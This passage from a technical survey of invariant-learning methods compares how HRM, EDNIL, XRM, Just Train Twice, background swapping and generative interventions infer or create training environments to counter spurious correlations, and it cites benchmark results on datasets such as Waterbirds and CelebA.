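The correct solution is therefore a fixed point of the procedure, but the theorem doesn't show that the procedure reaches it from a poor start, or that there are no other fixed points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the clustering converges. The theorem also relies on strong assumptions, including that the label equals a function of the invariant features plus noise that is independent of the whole input. This requirement fails when a spurious feature is an effect of the label, as colour is in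 Colored MNIST, because the colour then carries information about the noise.

In the main simulation, a linear model predicts a number from ten columns. One column is spurious because the sampling favours points where its value is close to the noise-free label. Of the 2,000 training points, 95% come from an environment where this correlation is strong and positive, and 5% from one where it is weaker and negative. Across ten test environments, the largest error was 0.608 for ERM, 0.577 for HRM stopped after one round and 0.465 for full HRM, so most of HRM's improvement over ERM came from the later rounds. IRM, which was given the true environments, had a largest error of 0.472.

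HRM also did well when the spurious column was an effect of the label, even though this breaks the theorem's assumption. Its error stayed between 0.314 and 0.322 across all ten environments, while ERM's rose from 0.290 to 0.689. (The same experiment is a poor guide to EIIL, whose error was lower than ERM's in all three training environments. ERM minimises average training error, so the two were probably not fitted under the same conditions.)

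HRM did less well in an outside test. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) compared it with their own method, which trains jointly with auxiliary variables. HRM scored 50%, the same as chance, on each of six synthetic two-class problems. It did better than ERM at predicting house prices, with a worst-case squared error of 0.572 against 0.670. HRM thus seems better suited to regression than to classification.

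### Features hidden in pixels

A mask over columns doesn't help with images, since no pixel is purely shape or purely colour. Clustering on a deep network's internal representation instead is also a problem, because a network that is learning to be invariant gradually discards the spurious features that the clustering module needs.

The kernelised version, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, uses a fixed set of features instead. For an input x, these are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at initialisation, φ(x) = ∇w f(x; w₀). For a wide network that stays close to its initial weights w₀,

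f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + φ(x)·(w − w₀),

so training the network is approximately a linear regression on φ(x). A singular value decomposition compresses φ(x) to a short vector u(x) with 10 to 25 components. Invariant learning on these components gives a direction θ, and the method obtains the variant part by subtracting each sample's projection onto it:

Ψ(x) = u(x) − (⟨u(x), θ⟩ / ‖θ‖²) θ.

This plays the same role as 1 − M. The next round of clustering uses Ψ(x), and an extra loss term moves the actual network towards θ.

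The test used a version of Colored MNIST with 20% label noise and 2,500 images per environment, with settings chosen without test data. Test accuracy was 10.6% for ERM, 28.2% for plain HRM, 46.8% for IRM with the original environments and 54.2% for EIIL. Kernelised HRM reached 29.6% after one round and 64.8% after all rounds. The maximum possible was 80%. On a simpler synthetic task, the extra rounds added only five to seven points.

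These averages come from five runs, and Liu and colleagues describe the variance as small. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) ran kernelised HRM ten times on Colored MNIST and found high variance, with an average of 58.0% and a standard deviation of 11.5 points. The method needed so much computation that they ran it on 5,000 images instead of 50,000.

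### EDNIL

Huang and colleagues' own method, EDNIL, replaces the clusters with a neural network that has one shared encoder and several output heads, one for each environment. They want the inferred environments E to meet two conditions, which they take from Lin and colleagues. With X_c for the invariant features and X_v for the spurious ones, these are:

- H(Y | X_c) = H(Y | X_c, E), so the environment adds nothing to what the invariant features reveal about the label.
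- H(Y | X_v) − H(Y | X_v, E) > 0, so the environment does add something to what the spurious features reveal.

A sample probably belongs to the environment whose head predicts it best:

P(e | x, y) ∝ exp(−ℓ(f_e(Ψ(x)), y) / τ).

Here Ψ is the encoder, f_e is the head for environment e, and a smaller τ makes the assignment more decisive. Three losses train this network. The diversification loss is the negative log-probability of each sample's most likely environment. Lowering it improves the best head's prediction for that sample and worsens the others', which helps meet the second condition. The label-independence loss penalises mutual information between environment and label, to prevent the useless split by label that EIIL can produce. The invariance-preserving loss provides the feedback by penalising differences between environments in the current invariant predictor's loss, with that predictor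 frozen. This helps meet the first condition.

EDNIL then trains a separate network with IRM on the inferred environments, alternating between updates to the two networks. Because early environments are unreliable, it weights each environment by the average confidence of its assignments and delays the full IRM penalty until 20% to 80% of the training steps have passed.

The table gives accuracy (%) in the hardest test condition. Huang and colleagues tuned every method on data distributed like the training set, and gave IRM an ideal split based on the known spurious feature.

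| Dataset and hardest condition | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM, ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Confounded, correlation reversed | 40.7 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Colored MNIST, colour reversed | 21.7 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 72.8 | 68.6 | 78.6 | 83.2 |
| SNLI, misleading hypotheses | 52.6 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 56.9 |

SNLI has the same task as MNLI, and the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis) is often enough to predict the answer. This shortcut arose naturally when people wrote the sentences. EDNIL gains less than two points on SNLI, and even the ideal split gains only about four, so better inference of the environments could not have added much. The Waterbirds figures are not comparable with those in earlier sections because Huang and colleagues merged the original validation set, where backgrounds are balanced, into the training data.

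Removing the label-independence loss from EDNIL lowered its accuracy on Adult-Confounded to 41.3%, about the same as ERM, because the environments reproduced the labels. Removing only the feedback from the invariant predictor lowered accuracy to 72.5% and made results vary more between runs. Feedback therefore adds about five points here, far less than in kernelised HRM, perhaps because EDNIL's first environments are already good.

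### When the first split is wrong

Alternation can repair random errors in the first split. Take the pooled Colored MNIST data from the previous section, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Suppose the first split separates images by whether colour agrees with the label, but puts a random 20% of them in the wrong environment. Colour then agrees with the label 96% of the time in one environment and 59% in the other, while shape stays at 75% in both. The predictor therefore keeps shape and leaves colour as the variant part, and clustering on colour alone produces the split without the errors.

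But if the first split follows shape agreement, the harmful split from the previous section, the predictor keeps colour and shape becomes the variant part. Clustering on shape then reproduces the same split, so more rounds do not correct it. EDNIL's losses would not penalise this split either, because the colour-based predictor does equally well in both environments, the environments are independent of the label, and each head predicts its own samples perfectly.

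HRM's clustering objective favours one of these two starting points. With two clusters and a small σ, it is lowest when as many samples as possible follow a single rule, here "the label matches the colour". HRM therefore tends to treat the stronger predictor as the spurious one. This is correct for Colored MNIST, but Lin and colleagues built a counterpart, MCOLOR, in which colour determines the label (with some noise) and shape is spurious. Its pooled training data have the same joint distribution of colour, shape and label as Colored MNIST, so HRM should again keep shape, which is right only 10% of the time at test. Lin and colleagues did not run HRM on MCOLOR, but EIIL, which also splits by colour agreement, scored 17.8% on it, compared with 80.1% for ERM.

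The same example may explain why Creager and colleagues saw no benefit when they tried alternating updates in EIIL. Once the network has switched from colour to shape, it errs on the images where shape predicts the wrong label. The next split by errors separates these images from the rest, which pushes the network back to colour. Requiring invariance across every split found so far would stop the cycle, but colour fails on one split and shape on the other, so only a constant prediction would meet the requirement on both. HRM and EDNIL avoid the cycle by splitting on features that the predictor does not use. This makes them more stable, but it also means they can settle on a wrong answer.

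### Joint methods since 2025

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaInfer, which removes the conflict between the two steps. DynaInfer learns to predict trajectories, such as the sizes of a predator and a prey population over time, when the parameters of the underlying equations differ between environments. Each environment's model combines a component shared by all environments with a small one specific to that environment. In every round, DynaInfer assigns each trajectory to the environment whose model predicts it best, then retrains all the components.

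Both steps lower the same loss, so the loss cannot rise from one round to the next. Liu, He and colleagues prove this assuming that each retraining finds the best possible parameters, which neural network training does not guarantee. The method resembles k-means clustering and, like it, can stop at a local optimum.

On the predator–prey system, with nine environments and four training trajectories in each, the mean squared test error was 0.074 when all trajectories were assigned to one environment, 0.000079 with DynaInfer and 0.000070 with the true environments. But with two other base models, DynaInfer's error was roughly six times the error with the true environments. DynaInfer also solves an easier problem than HRM. It keeps what is specific to each environment and uses the start of a test trajectory to identify the environment, so it doesn't need to identify which feature is spurious.

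Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, keep the adversarial search but use auxiliary variables to infer missing environment labels, rather than relying on inputs and labels alone. Their method computes soft environment memberships from these variables so as to maximise the invariance penalty. A second adversary raises the weights of difficult samples within each environment, and a further penalty stops it from concentrating the weight on a few samples. The predictor minimises a loss and an invariance penalty that both use these weights.

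In the hardest of three synthetic settings, sharing the weights across both terms raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, from 60.5% when the weights applied only to the loss. All methods in that comparison received the true environments, so the gain comes from the reweighting and not from better environment inference.

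## Inferring environments from mistakes on held-out data

EIIL uses a model's mistakes to find the samples where the shortcut fails, but a fully trained network makes no mistakes on its own training data. One solution is to prevent the model from learning those samples. Another is to use its mistakes on held-out samples, which it cannot have memorised.

### Keeping the first model biased

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a correlated cue does harm only when it is easier to learn than the target. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, colour matched the digit in 99% of training images and was unrelated to it at test time. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the digit did not mislead it. When the network was trained to name the digit,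 the loss on images that fit the cue quickly fell towards zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell.

Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. The first minimises the generalised cross-entropy

ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a sample with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and a sample with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the exceptions have little influence on the first network. The second network weights each sample by L₁/(L₁ + L₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on it. The weight is close to 1 when only the first network does badly. With colour matching the digit in 99.5% of training images, this raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%.

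In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) limit the first model by stopping its ERM training early, after a set number of epochs, and collect the training samples it misclassifies. They train a second network on the training data with each of these samples repeated many times. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%.

The collected samples only roughly match the intended ones. They included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up just 19.1% of the set. The per-group rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 53% of the set were waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. They suspect class imbalance is the cause, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. The waterbirds on water still helped, because removing them lowered accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every collected sample with a random one from the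 same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images.

Recomputing the set from the second network's errors every ten epochs reduced accuracy to 77.1%. The drop may come from the same cycling between features that alternating updates can cause in EIIL.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) introduces Learning to Split, a method that divides a dataset using mistakes on held-out data. A network called the Splitter first divides the dataset at random into a training part and a testing part. A second network, the Predictor, trains on the first part and makes predictions for the second. The Splitter then learns to move correctly predicted samples out of the testing part and keep the mispredicted ones there. Each round trains a new Predictor from scratch, and the process usually converges within 50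 rounds. Over time, the counterexamples to the shortcut collect in the testing part, so the Predictor is no longer trained on them.

Some splits are hard for uninteresting reasons, such as a training part that is tiny or contains only waterbirds. One penalty discourages these splits by keeping about 75% of the samples in the training part, and another by keeping the class proportions similar in both parts. The 75% comes from a study of tipping points in human social conventions, so there is little reason to expect it to suit a particular dataset. On MNLI, where negation words such as "not" often accompany the label "contradiction", the Predictor's accuracy was 79.4% on a random split and 27.8% on the learned one.

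### The dependence on labelled validation data

These methods have settings that control how biased the first model is. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Researchers usually chose these settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of discovering environments, because someone must already have labelled them. They compiled the following worst-group accuracies (%), with and without group labels for the validation data.

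| Method | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 66.4 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 53.0 |
| EIIL | 78.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 41.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 48.3 |

CelebA contains celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the misleading cue. The figures come from several papers, which is presumably why ERM seems to do better on CelebA without group labels than with them. Both CelebA figures for EIIL come from Bao and Barzilay. Their ERM model scored 41.1% without group labels, so EIIL did no better than ordinary training in that setting.

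Liu and colleagues report an even larger drop in worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice, to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, when they tuned the method for average accuracy. They found that this tuning usually selects weaker regularisation and longer training. Under those conditions, the first model fits the exceptions too.

A few labels may be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with a twentieth. But someone must still know what the shortcut is to label it, and the labels are more useful for training a classifier to recognise the misleading cue. Bao and Barzilay trained one on the validation data, used it to label the training data, and ran GroupDRO on the resulting groups. This simple baseline scored 88.2% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, higher than any method in the table.

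Learning to Split can work without group labels because the trained Splitter also divides the validation data. With GroupDRO in the last step, it reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. It is slow, and Pezeshki and colleagues found that its Waterbirds accuracy rose or fell by up to seven points when they changed the 75% target and the early-stopping rule.

### Cross-Risk Minimization

Their alternative, Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), also uses mistakes on held-out data, but it relabels the exceptions instead of moving them out of the training data. It has five steps.

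1. Divide the training data at random between two networks, the twins. Each twin trains only on its own half.
2. At every training step, have each twin also predict the labels of the other twin's half. Every training sample then has one held-out prediction.
3. If the held-out prediction is class ŷ with probability p, change the sample's current label to ŷ with probability (p − 1/C) · C/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes.
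4. Continue training the twins on the changed labels until they converge.
5. Compare both twins' predictions with the original labels. Put a sample in one environment if both are right and in the other if either is wrong.

With two classes, the probability in step 3 simplifies to 2p − 1. Suppose a waterbird on land is in twin A's half, and twin B predicts "landbird" with probability 0.9. The label changes to "landbird" with probability 0.8. At p = 0.55 the probability would be 0.1, and at p = 0.5 it would be zero. The twins start with zero weights in their last layer, so at first every prediction has p = 0.5 and no labels change. Because the draw happens at every step, the label of an example with a confident mistake usually changes within a few steps. The chance that it stays the same through three draws at 0.8 is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A label can also change back if the held-out prediction returns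 to the original class.

Relabelling makes the twins more biased because it removes the evidence against the shortcut. Twin A would otherwise have to learn that this bird on a forest background is a waterbird. After the change, the sample fits the rule "forest means landbird", so twin A can predict its label from the background alone. As twin A's predictions become more biased, they change more labels in twin B's half. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber".

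In the extreme case, if every Colored MNIST label that conflicts with colour changes, the spurious feature (colour) goes from agreeing with 85% of the labels to agreeing with 100%. Agreement for the useful feature (shape) falls from 75% to 67.5% (63.75% + 3.75%, from the table of combinations given earlier).

A test on composite images supports this account. Each image had a handwritten digit above a picture of a coat or a dress, and the digit matched the clothing label in 99% of the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues compared each network's outputs before and after blanking out the digit. The ERM network relied mostly on the digit but partly on the clothing, while the XRM twins relied almost entirely on the digit. A GroupDRO network trained on XRM's environments gave nearly the same outputs with and without the digit. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 50.7% for ERM.

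XRM still has settings to choose, such as the learning rate. It trains the twins with several combinations of settings and keeps the combination with the most changed labels at the end, excluding any run that misclassifies a whole class. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels correlated strongly with the final network's worst-group accuracy, and nearly all the changed labels belonged to birds on mismatched backgrounds.

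Step 5 also applies to validation data, which neither twin has trained on. Combining the two environments with the class labels gives groups for both datasets, so it is possible to tune GroupDRO for worst-group accuracy without human group labels. (Anyone implementing XRM should save the original labels. The short program in the paper's appendix overwrites them and then compares the twins with the changed ones, which would hide most of the mistakes.)

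The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for methods that had no group labels for training or validation. CivilComments is the toxic-comment task from the section on EIIL.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| Learning to Split | 86.1 | 83.3 | 72.1 | – |
| Bias amplification | 89.1 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 79.3 |
| XRM | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |

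XRM averages 80.4%, almost the same as GroupDRO with human group labels. Bias amplification, a 2023 method that gives every training sample an extra variable to absorb whatever the network learns fastest, averages 79.8% without group labels. XRM's lead in accuracy is therefore under one point, and most of it comes from CelebA. Pezeshki and colleagues describe Just Train Twice, at 58.9%, as the second-best method without group labels, but bias amplification scores higher in their own table.

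XRM has a clearer advantage over Learning to Split in speed. On the same graphics card, one Waterbirds run took 10 minutes with XRM and about 20 hours with Learning to Split. XRM kept its pretrained image network frozen in these experiments, which probably explains some of the difference.

There is little evidence that each component is necessary. Pezeshki and colleagues say that holding out data and changing labels are both essential, but they give no figures for their ablations.

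They also ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with no recorded environments. The held-out planes that the twins classified correctly were typically in blue skies, and the correctly classified deer were in green landscapes. The misclassified images looked less typical. This suggests that background colour is a shortcut in CIFAR-10, though an unusual picture can also be hard to classify for other reasons.

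### Mislabelled and difficult samples

A wrong label produces the same kind of mistake as a misleading background. Bao and Barzilay acknowledge that their Splitter can make the testing part hard by filling it with mislabelled samples. Improving the worst group would then force the final network to memorise the wrong labels. Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, an earlier method for training on noisy labels, also uses confident held-out mistakes, but treats them as signs of wrong labels.

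A small amount of label noise could do a lot of damage. Suppose 5% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong, and the first model relied only on the background. It would misclassify about 228 birds on mismatched backgrounds, as intended, but also about 228 mislabelled birds on matching ones. The rarest group, waterbirds on land, would be affected most, because the misclassified images labelled "waterbird" would include about 53 real waterbirds on land and 175 mislabelled landbirds on land. GroupDRO would then concentrate on a group in which about three-quarters of the labels were wrong.

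Choosing the XRM run with the most changed labels does not protect against mislabelled samples, because they also count as changes. XRM still does well on Colored MNIST, where 25% of the labels are flipped at random, because the colour follows the final label and so a flip does not make a colour-based model wrong. Label noise is more harmful when it arises after the spurious feature is already in the image, as when annotators carelessly label photographs.

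Correctly labelled samples can cause the same confusion if they are difficult. On MNLI, the set that Just Train Twice collected included 67.1% of the worst group, but this group made up only 2.2% of the set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. These rates imply that the set contained roughly 30% of all training samples, most of them presumably hard for reasons unrelated to negation words. Repeating the set's samples still raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, a much smaller gain than on Waterbirds.

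Testing on held-out data helps with one version of this problem, where a network makes mistakes throughout the dataset because it is too small or has trained too briefly. Bao and Barzilay point out that such a network's accuracy will be low on both parts of a random split, so the gap between them stays small. The gap grows only when a rule that works in one part fails in the other. Held-out testing does not help with wrong labels, because a Splitter that is given the label can still collect the mislabelled samples in one part.

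### When the first model mixes features

The arguments so far assume that the first model relies on the shortcut alone. Suppose instead that a model for Colored MNIST predicts the label that colour and shape indicate when they agree, and picks a label at random when they conflict. The images it classifies correctly, 80% of the total, form environment 1, and the images it misclassifies form environment 2.

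| Feature | Agrees with the label in environment 1 (%) | Agrees with the label in environment 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 93.0 | 53.1 |
| Shape | 86.7 | 28.1 |

Both features now look unstable, shape more so than colour, so an invariant learner has no stable feature to rely on. A partly biased first model can therefore produce a misleading split, not just a noisier version of the right one.

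XRM changes labels to prevent this. Twins trained on the original Waterbirds labels would, like any ERM network, classify many mismatched birds correctly and leave them in the wrong environment. Changing the labels pushes the twins further towards whichever feature they learned first, even if that feature is the useful one. In tests on several versions of Colored MNIST, XRM failed when the invariant feature was the easier one to learn.

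### Clusters, margins and pretrained models

A fully trained network may retain information about the shortcut even when it makes no training errors. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) trains an ordinary ERM network on Colored MNIST and groups the images into eight clusters by the network's internal representations. It treats samples from the less common class in each cluster as those that conflict with the shortcut. One environment contains these samples, and the other combines them with an equal number from the clusters' majority classes.

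IRM trained on the two environments scored 68.0% on the reversed test set, compared with 16.9% for ERM and 68.4% for EIIL. Ordinary training on the balanced environment alone reached 65.7%, so most of the gain came from rebalancing the data.

Le and colleagues say that their method places no restrictions on the reference model, but the method still depends on what that model has learned. On average, 99.99% of a cluster's images had the same colour and 85.1% had the same label, which is almost exactly how often colour agrees with the label. The images from the less common class in each cluster are therefore nearly the same ones that a colour-based classifier gets wrong. If the representations had clustered by shape, the method would have picked out images whose labels don't match their shapes. Le and colleagues tested the method only on Colored MNIST, so it is unclear whether clusters in real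 photographs would be as clean.

*ProME* creates environments from a network while it is still training. It computes a margin for each sample, which is the similarity of the sample's representation to the average of its own class minus its similarity to the average of the nearest other class. It then splits the data at the median margin. The low-margin half should contain more samples that conflict with the shortcut.

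An even split limits how much the two environments can differ when few images break the spurious correlation. Waterbirds has only 240 mismatched training images out of 4,795, so even if all of them fell in the lower half, the background would still match the bird in 90% of that half. That difference may be enough for IRM, but not for GroupDRO.

*ProME* reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. However, it uses group-labelled validation data to retrain the last layer and to choose among saved versions of the network, so it removes the need for group labels only from the first stage.

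Pretrained models that connect images with text offer another source of information about shortcuts. *PRISM* (2025) uses a large language model to guide corrections to the image representations of CLIP. CLIP represents images and sentences in the same space, so a spurious association found in text can guide the correction. *PRISM* notes that identifying spurious attributes otherwise requires knowledge of the task or an outside dataset. The language model can supply some of this knowledge, but a shortcut peculiar to one dataset, such as a mark left by a particular scanner, may not appear in any text.

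Methods that record only whether a model was right or wrong have a further problem when the data contains several shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) defines a separate group for every combination of the label and the spurious attributes. UrbanCars has two labels, two backgrounds and two kinds of accompanying object, which makes eight groups. XRM's single right-or-wrong flag, combined with the label, gives only four, so samples with different misleading cues must share a group.

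No split of the data can recover a combination that the dataset lacks. Le and colleagues describe a skin-cancer dataset in which almost half the images of benign lesions, but none of the images of malignant ones, show a coloured patch that hospital staff had stuck to the patient's skin. A network can learn from this data that a patch means "benign". Neither the training data nor a held-out half contains a malignant lesion with a patch to contradict this, so someone would have to create such an image.

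## Creating environments by changing the samples

In the skin-cancer dataset, pasting coloured patches into images of malignant lesions or erasing them from images of benign ones can break the link between patches and benign lesions. Each edited version of the data is a generated environment. If the edits make the spurious feature fully independent of the label, IRM and GroupDRO become unnecessary, because ERM gains nothing from using that feature. The hard part is changing the patches without changing anything relevant to the diagnosis.

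### When an edit counts as an intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give a condition for this. In their causal graph, a hidden variable influences both the label y and the environment d, which they call the domain. The domain produces the features h_d, and the label produces the features h_y. These features together determine the image, x = f(h_d, h_y). In photographs of cows and camels, the hidden variable could be the country. Photographs taken in Switzerland are more likely to show both cows and green pasture, so the pasture predicts the cow without causing it.

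A real intervention would mean walking a cow into a desert. An edit, written aug, simulates one if

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

where do(h_d) replaces the domain features with random values that do not depend on the label. In words, editing the finished picture must give the same result as resetting the landscape before taking the picture, with the same cow in front of the camera.

Random rotation meets this condition on a version of MNIST in which each domain shows digits at a different angle and the mix of digits varies between domains. Rotating every training image by a random angle raised average accuracy on an unseen angle from 85.7% to 95.9%. On Colored MNIST, random changes of hue, combined with small shifts in position, gave 74.1% accuracy, close to the 75% ceiling and above IRM's 66.9%. But the hue change came from a list of ten candidate edits drawn up by people.

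In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the 1,241 images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of the 3,554 images with a land background. If we randomise the backgrounds, replacing each with water or land by a coin toss, both figures become about 23%, the share of waterbirds in the whole training set. The background then no longer helps predict whether the bird is a waterbird.

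Keeping the original images in the training set weakens this effect. With one randomised copy of each image alongside the original, waterbirds make up 44% of the water images and 10% of the land images. With four copies, the figures are 30% and 17%, so some of the correlation remains.

### Three kinds of edit

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for edits that do quite different things. Take a photograph of a gull on a lake.

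| Edit | What changes | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising a spurious factor | The background, drawn at random for every image | Kept | The gull on whatever scene comes up, possibly another lake |
| Label-preserving counterfactual | One chosen spurious feature of one image | Kept | The same gull, in the same pose, in front of a forest |
| Label-flipping edit | The features that determine the label | Flipped | A sparrow on the same lake |

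A counterfactual changes only one sample, but Ilse and colleagues point out that generating many counterfactuals of each image with random backgrounds amounts to randomising the background across the whole dataset.

A label-flipping edit does not change the spurious feature, but it still breaks the feature's correlation with the label, because the same lake now appears once with "waterbird" and once with "landbird". However, the edit works only through the invariant features that the editor chooses to change, which is a serious weakness.

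### Replacing the background

The most direct test of generated environments is to remove the rare groups from the training data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) presents a method called AutoBackSwap. Roder and Schweighofer trained networks on Waterbirds with and without its 240 mismatched images.

1. Label patches of a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds) as bird or background, and train a small network to do the same for the rest.
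2. Cut out each bird and fill the hole with an image-completion network.
3. During training, paste each bird onto a randomly chosen background, after resizing, moving and rotating the bird.

The method picks a class at random, then picks a background from that class's images. Since 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, each bird is equally likely to get a water or a land background. This works without labels for which backgrounds show water.

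| Method | Worst-group accuracy, all groups (%) | Worst-group accuracy, no mismatched birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| GroupDRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| An earlier background-editing method, given exact bird outlines | 85.7 | 79.1 |

AutoBackSwap beat the best of these by more than two points with all groups and by 13.1 points without the mismatched birds. The reweighting methods fail in the second setting because the training data contain no counterexamples to reweight. (The GroupDRO score is lower than in earlier sections partly because Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by average validation accuracy.)

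Results on Waterbirds overstate how well this kind of edit works, because AutoBackSwap repeats the operation that created the dataset. In an ordinary photograph, a gull's reflection or the light on its feathers would also reveal the lake. The quality of the filled-in background seems to matter less, since scrambling the pixels in the hole or leaving it unfilled often worked nearly as well.

A large pretrained model cannot yet replace such training. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, scored 70.6% on the worst group even when prompted to ignore the background.

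Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can draw new backgrounds instead of reusing old ones. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use pretrained detection and segmentation models to find the bird in each Waterbirds image, then have a diffusion model redraw everything else. They give each image four new backgrounds: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. They discard a variant if the detector can no longer find the bird.

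They then train the network to give variants of the same bird similar representations, using the contrastive loss

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) ].

Here z and z⁺ represent two variants of one bird, the sum runs over every other image in the batch, sim is cosine similarity and τ is 0.2. The loss falls when the network recognises the same bird against different backgrounds, which the background cannot help it do. A final stage trains the classifier with GroupDRO.

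Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, about the same as the 92.4% and 92.3% that Yadav and colleagues list for two earlier methods, and they used group labels for both training and validation. Without the contrastive stage, accuracy fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% they list for GroupDRO on the original photographs. The generated backgrounds alone therefore gave no clear benefit when group labels were available. Removing the lower learning rates for early layers reduced accuracy more, to 85.8%.

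The lead was larger on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the misleading cue is the indoor or outdoor setting. The method scored 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best earlier method, though both scores varied by about two points between runs.

### Steering an image generator

Cutting and pasting can change a photograph's background but not its camera angle. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) changes properties such as camera angle inside BigGAN, a network that generates a picture from a class name and a vector of random numbers. Earlier research had found that certain directions in BigGAN's internal layers correspond to viewpoint, background and similar properties, and that each direction has much the same effect on different classes.

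Their method generates an image, picks one of the 60 directions that account for most of the variation, and moves the internal features h by a random amount. Apart from a centring term,

h* = h + σ s r,

where r is the direction, s is the random step and σ is the typical spread of the features along r. The generator then draws the image again from the changed features. Directions and steps come from the same distribution for every class, so the added variation does not depend on the label.

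These interventions apply to generated images. Mao and colleagues also tried to find the internal features that would reproduce real photographs, but the reconstructions were too inaccurate to give good results. They instead used style transfer to copy some of the changed properties onto the photographs.

The main test was ObjectNet, a set of photographs whose makers varied the background and viewpoint to remove the usual correlations. A ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, the standard photograph collection, had a published accuracy of 30.0%. The full method reached 39.4%, but the network reached 37.4% with the same rotations and colour changes and no generated images, so the interventions added two points.

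The results on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, are more impressive. For a smaller network, the error relative to an older reference network fell from 87.2% to 74.7%, while adding unsteered BigGAN images lowered it only to 86.5%.

Mao and colleagues also prove that a good intervention tightens the bounds on the causal effect of an image on its label. The distance between the bounds is 1 − P(x|z), where P(x|z) is the probability of image x under intervention z. Any particular image is extremely unlikely, so the bounds still span nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and the main support for the method comes from the experiments.

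### Generators that copy the bias

A generator learns the joint distribution of images and labels, including its spurious correlations. If most ladles in the training photographs are held by a hand, most generated ladles will be too. Mao and colleagues found that adding unsteered images barely changed a small network's accuracy on ObjectNet, from 20.5% to 20.6%, while adding steered images raised it to 22.1%.

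They also estimated how much bias ImageNet contains. They trained a network to recognise which changes they had made to generated images, applied it to real photographs, and predicted the object's class from the network's output alone. The predictions were up to eight times better than chance. This estimate is a lower bound because it covers only the properties that the generator can vary. The interventions can also change only those properties, so if the generator has no direction for removing the hand, steering will not produce a ladle without a hand.

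In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) try to correct the bias without group labels. They cluster the images of each class by their features in a pretrained network and give each cluster its own invented word. They then fine-tune a diffusion model on prompts that combine the class name with the cluster's word. To balance the data, they generate more images for the small clusters. They train with ERM on the real and generated images, then retrain the last layer on a generated set that covers the clusters evenly.

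Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA. Luo and colleagues compare these results with several methods that use no group labels, but not with XRM. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments, XRM scored slightly lower than this on Waterbirds and higher on CelebA.

Although this method generates images, it is closer to reweighting than to an intervention. Each invented word belongs to one class, so the method can produce more waterbirds on land only if the training set already has some. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a small cluster may reflect pose or lighting rather than a spurious feature.

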